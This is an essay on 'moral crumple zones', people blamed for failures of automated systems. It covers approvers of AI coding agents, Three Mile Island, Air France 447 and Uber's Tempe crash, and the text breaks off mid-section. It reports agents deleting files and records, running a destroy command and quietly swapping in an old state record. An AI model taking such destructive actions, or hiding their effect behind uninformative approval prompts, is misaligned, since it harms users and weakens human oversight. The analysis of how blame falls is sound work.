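# Moral crumple zones: how people who approve the actions of AI agents come to carry the blame

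## What a moral crumple zone is

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over what the system did. The cultural anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term in work on aircraft autopilots, nuclear plants and self-driving cars. The term also fits a newer arrangement, in which AI agents do work on a computer, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, and ask a person to approve some of their actions first.

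Suppose an office manager at a small firm asks a coding agent to delete duplicate files from a project folder. The agent writes a script to do this and requests permission to run it. The window shows the script's file name and buttons to approve or reject it. The manager cannot read code, and she has already approved thirty such requests that afternoon. She approves this one too, and the script deletes three years of customer records. When she complains, the company that sells the agent replies that its product runs nothing without the user's approval, and that her approval is in the log.

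Similar things have happened to real users. In July 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complained in *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning* that a script had wiped a folder of personal notes. The user had seen no request for confirmation and would have refused, they wrote, "if I had known". A reply that appears to come from Cursor's staff conceded that the product's checks miss deletions inside scripts, and advised users to review such scripts themselves. On Google's developer forum, Nikolay Tolochko reported in *Formal Complaint Regarding Deletion of a Critical Project File* that Google's coding tool Antigravity had deleted a key file. In April 2026 another customer asked him, "why did you approve it?" Tolochko answered that of course he had given permission for the work, but that he would never knowingly approve a destructive command.

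Elish posted a working paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*, in 2016 and later published a revised version under the same title as a journal article. In the article, Elish (2019) describes how responsibility "may be misattributed to a human actor who had limited control" over an automated system. The definition applies whether the human ends up in that position "accidentally or intentionally".

The name comes from cars. Engineers build the front and rear of a car to crumple in a crash and absorb force that would otherwise reach the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology, chiefly its reputation. In Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), Elish called pilots "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault". If people blame the office manager for losing the records, they treat the agent as having worked as intended,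 and the company has no reason to change a prompt that shows only a file name. The misplaced blame is unfair to her, and it leaves the next customer with the same hazard.

### Four senses of "responsible"

In its reply to the office manager, the company combines three claims: that she clicked, that the loss is therefore her fault, and that the company owes her nothing. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate such claims using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A person can be responsible for a harm in the sense that they caused it, had a role that carried a duty concerning it, deserve blame for it, or are legally liable to be punished or to pay compensation.

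It takes little to count as a cause of a harm. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the office case, the set contains the faulty script, the request to run it, the click, and the absence of a backup. Without the click, the remaining conditions would not have been enough to produce the loss, so the manager did cause it. But the script and the missing backup also pass the test. A machine can pass it as easily as a person, and the test doesn't single out any one cause as the cause of the loss.

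Duties attach to roles before anything goes wrong. If the manager's employer told her to check whatever the agent proposes, checking is her responsibility in the everyday sense. Porter and colleagues also ask whether such a duty is sensible to assign. They want it to be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with the person's other tasks. Someone who cannot read code cannot vet scripts, so whoever gave the manager that job made a mistake.

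Blame is harder to settle. It depends, roughly, on whether she could have acted otherwise and could have foreseen the result. She could easily have clicked "reject", but she had very little ability to foresee what "approve" would do.

Legal liability can fall on yet another party. If the lost records harmed customers and a court found the manager negligent, her employer might have to compensate them, because the law often holds employers liable for their staff's wrongs. The manager might then take all the blame in the office but pay nothing, while the firm paid for a click that none of its directors made or knew about.

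Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for both blame and liability but sufficient for neither. People so readily move from identifying a cause to assigning blame that NHS England, which runs the English health service, has advised its patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether. A moral crumple zone forms in the same way. The last human action before the harm is the easiest to see, and observers tend to stop looking once they find it.

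### Scapegoats, gaps and barriers

Elish insists that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. Anyone can be made a scapegoat, with or without machines, but a moral crumple zone belongs to a position in a system. If a colleague replaced the office manager and the prompt stayed the same, the colleague would take the blame for the next deletion. The person in that position doesn't have to be innocent. The operators in Elish's two main cases, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, did make serious errors. Elish objects that the public story came to focus only on those errors.

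In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the "responsibility gap". Machines that learn can behave in ways that neither their makers nor their users could predict or control, so a harm may occur for which no one meets the usual conditions of moral responsibility. In a responsibility gap no one deserves the blame, while in a moral crumple zone a particular person *gets* it. The two can occur together, when people uncomfortable with a gap blame whoever was closest to the harm. But a crumple zone can also form when someone else does deserve blame. If a supplier knows that its safety checks miss deletions inside scripts and sells the product anyway, it is a good candidate for some of the blame that falls on the approver. Porter and colleagues are unwilling to let responsibility "simply evaporate". They argue that an AI system cannot bear it, because the system cannot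 choose to act otherwise, so it must trace back to people and institutions.

An older account explains why those people are hard to reach. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to holding anyone answerable for what computers do, and all of them are easy to find around a coding agent:

- **Many hands.** One company trains the model, another may build the editor around it, and an employer chooses the settings.
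- **Bugs.** People treat software faults as a fact of nature. The reply to the Cursor user called the hidden deletion a "known limitation".
- **Blaming the computer.** "The AI did it" ends the conversation without naming anyone.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies own and sell software while declining to answer for the harm it does.

Blaming the computer can protect the same people as a moral crumple zone, even though the human is blamed in one case and the machine in the other. Whether the verdict is "computer error" or "user error", nobody asks about the designers. In Elish's account, Nissenbaum's barriers help explain why gaps in accountability arise, while the moral crumple zone describes who absorbs the responsibility once they have arisen. Elish's concept therefore doesn't explain why a supplier is hard to hold to account.

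### How far the concept reaches

Elish also limits the article to cultural perceptions of blame, particularly American ones, and sets aside theories of legal liability. A court may clear someone whom the press has blamed. Porter and colleagues use a separate term, "liability sink", for a person who absorbs the legal burden. Elish does suspect that perceptions influence formal decisions through press coverage and accident reports, and that people who believe themselves at fault may never use their legal rights.

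Not every automated failure produces a moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A technician was operating it, yet the lawsuits were against the manufacturer, and a New York Times headline attributed the error to a "Computer Mistake". Elish points to the timing, since the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' reports of pain.

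Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents and the coverage of them, which shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Judging that people have misattributed responsibility also requires a prior view about where it belongs, and the definition doesn't specify how little control counts as "limited control".

A case from February 2026 shows the difficulty. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online data courses, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure according to a stored record of what exists. The agent ran a "destroy" command that wiped the course platform, including two and a half years of student work. Amazon's support staff restored the work about a day later. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, while Tom's Hardware blamed "improper supervision". Grigorev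 agreed, writing "This incident was my fault" in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

He is probably not a moral crumple zone, or only partly one. He had the skill to judge the command and the authority to stop it. He had overruled the agent's advice to keep two projects separate, and he saw it announce the destroy command and let it go ahead. But he had not noticed that the agent had earlier swapped in an old record that listed the live platform, which turned a clean-up of duplicates into the destruction of everything. Porter and colleagues say that such answers will often be matters of degree, as this one plainly is. The office manager, who could not have understood the script, is a much clearer case.

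### Agents and confirmation prompts

An agent works in a loop. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and a language model picks a first step, such as running a command. The surrounding software carries out the step and feeds the result back to the model, which picks the next one. OpenAI (2026) describes coding agents that review code repositories, run commands and use development tools, work people previously had to do themselves. The software may sometimes pause the loop to display a confirmation prompt, a request that a person approve or reject the next action.

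Agents take many steps without approval. According to OpenAI's documentation, its coding agent Codex, on the "Auto" preset, can read files, edit them and run commands inside its working folder without approval. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or run a command that needs the network. Actions through a connected app always require approval if the app has labelled them as destructive.

Users who loosen these settings approve whole classes of action in advance, and that choice can count against them later. In July 2026 OpenAI's Codex lead, Thibault Sottiaux, explained a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In the statement, which Willison (2026) quotes, he first pointed out that users had switched on full access without a sandbox, the barrier that confines an agent to part of a machine. He mentioned the model's "honest mistake" last. Amazon similarly blamed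 "user error", meaning misconfigured access controls, for a December 2025 outage that involved its agent Kiro. The user was one of Amazon's own staff. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

An approver is in much the same position as a pilot watching an autopilot. The machine does most of the work, while the person nominally has the final say and mainly has to catch the rare bad action among many good ones. Elish noted that in 2015 Tesla proposed having drivers "sign off" on an automated lane change by using the turn signal, which is close to a confirmation prompt.

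But an approver decides before the agent acts, and the agent waits. A pilot may have seconds to take over a machine in motion, whereas the office manager could have taken an hour or asked a colleague, so lack of time is a weaker excuse, at least where the employer allows the hour. In *Cursor deleted all my files and programs on windows 2 times*, another thread on Cursor's forum, a support-style reply recommends turning off automatic running, "so you can reject destructive commands before they run". This is sound advice for anyone who can recognise a destructive command, but it helps less when the danger lies in a sequence of steps, because the approver sees them one at a time. Grigorev thought the destroy command was logical, which it was when considered by itself.

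The click also leaves a record of who approved the action and when. A pilot who overlooks a warning has failed to act, and investigators must reconstruct what the pilot saw. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form in the immediate aftermath of an accident, before any inquiry has reported. An approval log is available within minutes, while working out why the agent wrote a faulty script may take weeks. The log cannot show what the office manager understood when she clicked. But if the supplier also stored what the prompt displayed, the log could help her by showing that she had only a file name to go on.

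## Nuclear power and aviation: how operators came to carry the blame

Elish's two main cases are the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Both involve trained professionals, so they are a harder test of the idea of a moral crumple zone than the office manager's case. Much like the file name in the office manager's prompt, an indicator light in the Three Mile Island control room was accurate but left the operators with a false picture of what the machine was doing.

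### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers were trying to clear a clogged pipe in the plant's second unit, which had been in commercial operation for three months. They accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's own cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a reactor core keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, so it must stay covered with water.

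A relief valve opened to release pressure that had built up in the reactor. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979), the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The operators believed that it had closed.

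They also had no direct gauge of how much cooling water remained. Elish explains that they had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full while the reactor was losing water. By then an emergency system had started automatically and was pumping in 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned to worry about overfilling, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute, which was the mistake that mattered most. The Kemeny Commission found that if they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. Instead, more than a third of it melted, though the accident killed nobody directly.

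Two weeks later the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline, "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story on the later official report began by saying that operators had turned a minor accident into a major one. It mentioned only at the end that the plant's design had made the accident hard to control. Elish notes that such coverage drew on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. The management and the NRC both had reasons to prefer a story that blamed only the operators.

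The Kemeny Commission wrote that inappropriate operator action was "the major factor that turned this incident into a serious accident", but denied that operator error was the fundamental cause. The commissioners pointed to poor training, confusing procedures and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off within minutes, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. They thought these problems made an accident of this kind "eventually inevitable". Elish quotes an early line in the report, where the commission wrote that only "human failures" made the accident a major one, and she reads it as contrasting faulty people with sound equipment. That is a fair reading of the line, but the commissioners traced the shortcomings to the utility, its suppliers and the NRC, so "human failures" could include those of the people running those organizations.

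The best evidence that the trouble lay in the operators' position, rather than in the particular people on shift, is that a crew at another plant had already made the same mistake. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also relied on a misleading rise in the water level and wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps, which suggests that replacing the crew would do little to prevent the mistake. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of its power, the leak lasted about 20 minutes, and nothing serious came of it. According to the Kemeny Commission, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer then urged the company "in the strongest terms" to send operators clear instructions. No new instructions had gone out by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island, 13 months after the engineer's memorandum.

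Elish is too kind to the operators on one point. Workers had left valves on the backup water lines closed after a test two days earlier. Two lights in the control room showed this, though she writes that nothing did. Operators told the Kemeny Commission that a maintenance tag hid one of the lights, and nobody knows why the operator on duty missed the other. Management is also partly to blame, since it tolerated a control room in which at least 52 alarms were always lit, according to a shift supervisor's testimony.

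### Air France Flight 447

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Pilots fly the aircraft, an Airbus A330, through computers that in normal conditions override any input that would make it stall. A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Pilots recover by pointing the nose down.

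About three hours and forty minutes after take-off, ice crystals blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The captain was on his rest break, and two copilots were in the cockpit. Without consistent speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode called alternate law, which has no protection against a stall. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed. All the airspeed displays were working again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but by then the aircraft was entering a stall.

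A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. It stopped when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because below that speed the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings on which the warning depended. A pilot could hardly have worked this out on the spot. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, and raising the nose could silence it. The cockpit did not display the angle of attack, so the pilots could not check the warning against it.

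The controls made matters worse because each pilot had his own sidestick and could not feel through it what the other was doing. Elish describes one copilot pushing forward while the other pulled back, neither aware of the conflict. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he could not make sense of the situation either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the tubes froze, killing everyone on board.

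France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012, after searchers had recovered the flight recorders from the seabed. The investigators found that ice had started the sequence and that the crew's responses had turned it into a crash, and also listed weaknesses in training and in the way the aircraft's systems informed the crew. Elish complains that American news outlets reduced this to a story about the pilots. CNN, for example, described pilots who "did not know how to react". It did not mention until the second half of the story that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and was starting to replace the tubes, but had not yet done so on this aircraft.

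Not every newspaper reported it that way. The British newspaper The Independent ran a story by Brisson (2012), *'Faulty data misled pilot' in 2009 Atlantic Air France crash*, which named both pilot errors and faulty readings. Elish limits her claim to American perceptions, so one British story does not refute it. But it shows that conclusions drawn from news coverage depend heavily on which articles one picks, and experiments on blame are a better test.

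### Acquittal and conviction

According to the chronology published by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), investigating judges dropped the criminal case against Airbus and Air France in August 2019. The appeal court revived it in May 2021 and sent both companies to trial for involuntary manslaughter. The trial court acquitted them on 17 April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), it found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident. The prosecutors had wanted the charges dropped, but they appealed the acquittal and asked for the maximum fine at the second trial in the autumn of 2025.

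On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the 2009 crash, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). Each must pay €225,000, which is a few minutes' revenue for either company, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

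The two courts disagreed mainly about causation, since the trial court had already found the companies careless. In the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), a list of the faults it upheld, the appeal judges find that each one contributed to the deaths indirectly but with certainty. They held that Airbus:

- gave crews no message explaining the failure in its first seconds, although such a message would have let them react properly;
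- had not yet introduced a stall recovery procedure, although experts thought the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet;
- kept the loss of airspeed readings in the category "major" when it belonged under "hazardous", so that the European regulator did not order corrective action and the aircraft stayed in service;
- was slow to tell airlines what it knew about icing.

They held that Air France had not trained its crews for the situation and had given too little weight to its own pilots' reports of icing in 2008 and 2009. Pascal Weil, who represented Air France at the trial, said the company could have offered high-altitude training but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary", according to Daily Sabah.

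Airbus argued that the pilots' faults alone had caused the accident and had broken any chain leading back to the company. The judges flatly rejected this, without needing to find that the pilots had flown well. In several findings, they said that a better display, procedure or training would have allowed the crew to react as they should have, which assumes that the crew did not. The judges treated the crew's errors as partly the result of the companies' faults, rather than as a competing explanation for the accident.

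Both companies announced appeals to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court. Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicts the dismissal of 2019, the acquittal of 2023 and what prosecutors had argued at those stages. Its statement does not mention what prosecutors argued at the second trial. Air France similarly said that its criminal liability had already been "ruled out twice", in a statement quoted in Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. Lawyers warned that the appeals could take years, and one who represents victims' families told Reuters that all the evidence could be heard a third time.

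The court's reversal, after an eight-week trial, mostly supports Elish's 2019 argument that blame had fallen on the pilots and missed other people who shaped the outcome. The head of the victims' association, whose son died in the crash, said that the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated". The French pilots' union, SNPL, which has an interest in the matter, said in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that nobody could now reduce the crash to an isolated human error.

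But the ruling also shows that blame can shift away from the operator, even seventeen years later. Elish writes about perceptions in the aftermath of an accident, so a late verdict is consistent with her account, though it would contradict the stronger claim that operators carry the blame permanently. The court's phrase "solely and entirely" goes further than Elish, who accepts that the pilots should have been able to recover. Readers who think responsibility can be shared may find that phrase as one-sided as the headlines were.

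The BEA and the court differ partly because they have different jobs. Safety investigators ask what to fix, and under European law their recommendations create no presumption of blame. The BEA's account of what the crew did and the court's view of who should answer for it can both be right. Analysts told Reuters that the verdict was unlikely to change regulators' view of the crash.

### The part left to fail

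Elish traces the pattern in aviation to two sets of rules. Her examples are American and did not apply to a French airliner over the Atlantic, but the reasoning behind them applies more generally.

The federal regulation 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. The rule has stayed the same for decades while software has taken over most of the flying, so pilots now have the same responsibility with less control.

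Regulators certify an autopilot only if the pilot can switch it off quickly or overpower it, according to *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015). If it malfunctions during climb, cruise or descent, the aircraft must stay safe even if the pilot waits three seconds before starting to correct the problem. During manoeuvres and approach, the delay is one second. Both delays start when the pilot recognises the malfunction. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that support either figure. The figures come from guidance for small aircraft, so they should not be assumed to apply to an A330.

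Suppose an autopilot meets conditions it cannot handle. It disconnects, an alarm sounds, and the pilot gets the seconds of warning that the standard requires. The pilot, who now has control of the aircraft and legal responsibility for it, is startled and does the wrong thing. Someone who checks each part separately will find that the autopilot met its specification, which leaves only the pilot to blame. In Elish's view, the failure was in the handover from autopilot to pilot, which no certificate covers.

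Flight 447 fits this quite well. The autopilot disconnected when it should have, and the pilots had far more than three seconds, but they had no explanation of what had gone wrong and little practice to fall back on. Human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, has found that pilots' awareness generally drops as automation increases and that their skills fade with disuse. The two copilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, and neither had trained in manual handling at high altitude. Loss of airspeed readings was classified as only "major" because the crew was assumed to be able to diagnose it quickly and apply the right procedure. The design relied on the pilots as a safeguard, but nobody had properly tested how they would perform under these conditions.

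Certification makes the pilot's failure the easiest one to name, but the pilot is not "the only part left to fail." The Pitot tubes physically failed, and the Paris judges readily named other faults that no component test would have revealed. Confirmation prompts could have the same effect. If the specification for a coding agent requires only that it ask before it deletes anything, an agent that asked the office manager about a file name has met it.

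### Autopilots in court

In the 1940s American journalists wrote about autopilots almost as replacements for pilots. Time magazine's report on the first fully automatic Atlantic crossing, in 1947, called the equipment "the Brain" and described crew members playing cards. Elish and Hwang studied the lawsuits that began in the 1950s and found that courts mostly fitted autopilots into existing law, leaving responsibility with the pilot and the airline rather than the equipment's makers.

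Courts have found pilots at fault for leaving the autopilot off. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet. The plaintiff blamed the air traffic controllers, but the court blamed the pilot because he had not engaged the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. In 1981, a trial court reasoned similarly about a pilot who had flown into clouds without using his autopilot. Elish and Hwang read the rules as also making a pilot responsible for using the autopilot wrongly, and even for acting on false information from it.

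Suits against manufacturers usually failed. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), a passenger aircraft had flown into a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had knocked an unguarded switch and turned off the autopilot without noticing. The suit against Bendix, which made the autopilot, failed because the equipment manual warned about the design. The advice to Cursor users to review deletion scripts themselves similarly makes users responsible for avoiding a hazard that the supplier has described.

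Manufacturers sometimes lose in court. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft Corp.*, an appeals court upheld a verdict against the aircraft's maker because there was enough evidence that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned when the pilot needed to disengage it. Such evidence is rare because crashes tend to destroy it, and electronic faults are harder to prove than mechanical ones. Two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs hardly ever win against autopilot makers.

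The cases only loosely fit Elish and Hwang's description of the human operator as a "liability sponge", because the defendant in the early ones was typically the airline. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a passenger was injured when a faulty autopilot threw the aircraft into a sudden manoeuvre. A jury sided with the airline, but an appeals court reversed the verdict because the airline had not proved that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. The history is therefore decent evidence that suppliers were not held liable, but weaker evidence that individual pilots paid. More often, the pilot took the blame in the official explanation, while the airline, as the deployer, paid the damages.

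Accident reports also tend to blame the pilot. After both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after take-off in 1934, the authorities gave the probable cause as pilot error because the pilot had not tried the right fuel tank. In the same report, they recorded that the fuel gauge had not worked properly and that supervisors had put the aircraft into service without finding out how much fuel it used. Elish and Hwang write, "Pilot error is the most convenient explanation for all parties except the pilot." They may be right, but a convenient explanation can still be true.

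### When blame reached the manufacturer

Elish offers a counterexample in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose overdoses led patients to sue the manufacturer. The technicians could have been blamed there too, because the overdoses happened when a technician quickly typed an incorrect series of commands. The machine then displayed an error that implied it had delivered no radiation, and the technician gave the patient another dose.

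Elish suggests that the technicians were not blamed partly because of the two-year delay and their lack of any warning. She adds that people could point to a software error in the Therac-25, whereas she argues that the systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 performed as designed and the problem lay in the design itself.

This contrast is a little too simple, because nobody designed the relief valve to stick or the Pitot tubes to freeze. The more useful difference may be what happened between the fault and the harm. A technician who saw the Therac-25's error message had no reason to think that another dose was dangerous. The stuck valve and the frozen tubes were survivable, and led to disaster only after people responded badly to signs that something was wrong. Observers can therefore point to a human decision. With a confirmation prompt, there is always such a decision, because the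 system is designed to wait until the approver clicks.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people ignored or discounted the Therac-25 incidents because of overconfidence in the machine's design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators.

The same paper discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that regulators grounded for well over a year after a series of fatal accidents. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many of the safety activities around a new subsystem it had added to the aircraft. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, and pilots were not told about the differences. Pilots who don't know how a system behaves have limited control over it, even if the rules give them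 final authority.

The tanker argument has the same weakness that Elish finds in autopilot certification. Boeing offered the equipment's record in one aircraft as proof that it would be safe in another, with different pilots who knew less about it.

For both the 737 MAX and Flight 447, the case against the manufacturer also depends heavily on information that it had and the crews lacked. The Babcock & Wilcox memorandum is the same kind of evidence for Three Mile Island, but the "human error" headlines appeared months before the commission reported.

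### The operators' errors and automation's record

The headlines have a good defense against much of this. At Three Mile Island, the automatic system responded correctly and the operators overrode it. A journalist who had covered the accident said in a 1999 documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps running. On Flight 447, recovering from a stall was basic airmanship, the aircraft had plenty of height, and Elish agrees that the pilots should have had the knowledge and the time to do it. Airline pilots also train for years and accept responsibility for everyone on board, whereas the office manager who installed a coding agent had no comparable training and accepted no comparable responsibility.

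Other Air France crews met this kind of icing in 2008 and 2009 and landed safely, which is probably the strongest point against the copilots. But investigators found that crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed, so in that respect the copilots of Flight 447 were ordinary. Their errors were grave, but the companies had warning that crews did not handle this failure as the safety case assumed. It seems reasonable to hold the pilots partly responsible, and much less reasonable to blame them alone.

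Automation has also made flying much safer, as Elish concedes in a footnote. Crew error was the official cause of most accidents to US carriers between 1978 and 1990, a period in which cockpits became more automated and the safety record improved. If automation prevents the routine accidents, the ones that remain will tend to be those in which a pilot had to take over a hard problem. Pilot error would then account for a large share of accidents even if pilots were as good as ever and investigators were perfectly fair. So the share alone cannot show that pilots are unfairly blamed or that they are the weak point.

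Aviation may well be safe partly because one person has clear final authority and knows it, though neither of Elish's papers tests this. But a rule about who must act in an emergency does not have to settle who is held responsible for it afterwards. The Kemeny Commission judged that "relatively few and not very expensive improvements" to the control room would have helped the operators at Three Mile Island considerably. One of those operators had complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the utility had changed nothing.

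## Supervised driving: people held at fault for automated cars

Airline pilots train for years to take over from an autopilot, and carmakers have given ordinary drivers much the same job. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers also do something very similar to answering a confirmation prompt.

### Signing off with a turn signal

Elish describes a proposal in which Tesla's cars would change lanes by themselves, but only after the driver approved the change by using the turn signal. The Wall Street Journal covered the plan in May 2015 under the headline "Who's Responsible When a Driverless Car Crashes? Tesla's Got an Idea".

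Drivers ordinarily use a turn signal to announce what they are about to do. Under this plan, the signal would also give the car permission to do it. The driver might mean only "I want to be in the next lane", which leaves the car to check for traffic, or might mean "I have looked, and the lane is clear". If the car then hit a motorcycle, the sensors would seem to be at fault in the first case and the driver in the second. Because the driver would have started the manoeuvre in both cases, Tesla could reply that its car had changed lanes on the driver's instruction.

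When Tesla released its Autosteer software that October, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said drivers were almost able to take their hands off the wheel. He also said they must keep their hands on it, and that this was "not a case of abdicating responsibility". Elish complains that Tesla stresses the car's autonomy elsewhere, while the human "retains all responsibility".

The turn signal is a good confirmation prompt because the driver has mirrors, a licence and practice in judging gaps, and is approving a single manoeuvre that is about to happen. The office manager, by contrast, had only a file name. If a driver signals without looking and the car hits someone, it seems fair to ask why the driver didn't look.

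But this kind of prompt covers only lane changes. The rest of the time the car steers and brakes without prompting the driver, who has to notice when it is about to make a mistake. This is much harder than answering a prompt, and this kind of supervision failed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver behind the wheel, was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

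The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the timeline.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified Herzberg as | Where it expected her to go | What the car or driver did |
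|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Nothing |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane | Nothing |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere | Car planned to steer around her |
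| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Car recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Car sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software could not work out where she was going. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for objects of that kind, such as driving along a lane. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. It therefore kept treating Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as something that had just appeared. Uber had also given the software no way to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although its safety drivers routinely encountered jaywalkers and trained for them.

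When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over, but the car gave her no sign that the delay had begun. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the car did not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

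The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system running, varying Herzberg's movements in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had a reputation to protect, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged the crash with a dummy on a closed course and got broadly similar results. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict between the systems by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking command should take priority.

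### Uber's oversight and the driver's phone

According to the NTSB, Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to log events on a laptop. It then replaced the second person with a tablet on the dashboard. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the footage, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash.

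Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes an email that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, sent to executives and lawyers on 13 March 2018, five days before Herzberg died. Miller urged them to put a second person back in each car and complained that drivers had been damaging cars nearly every other day in February.

Vasquez herself was badly inattentive. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. On her previous pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Her video-service account streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

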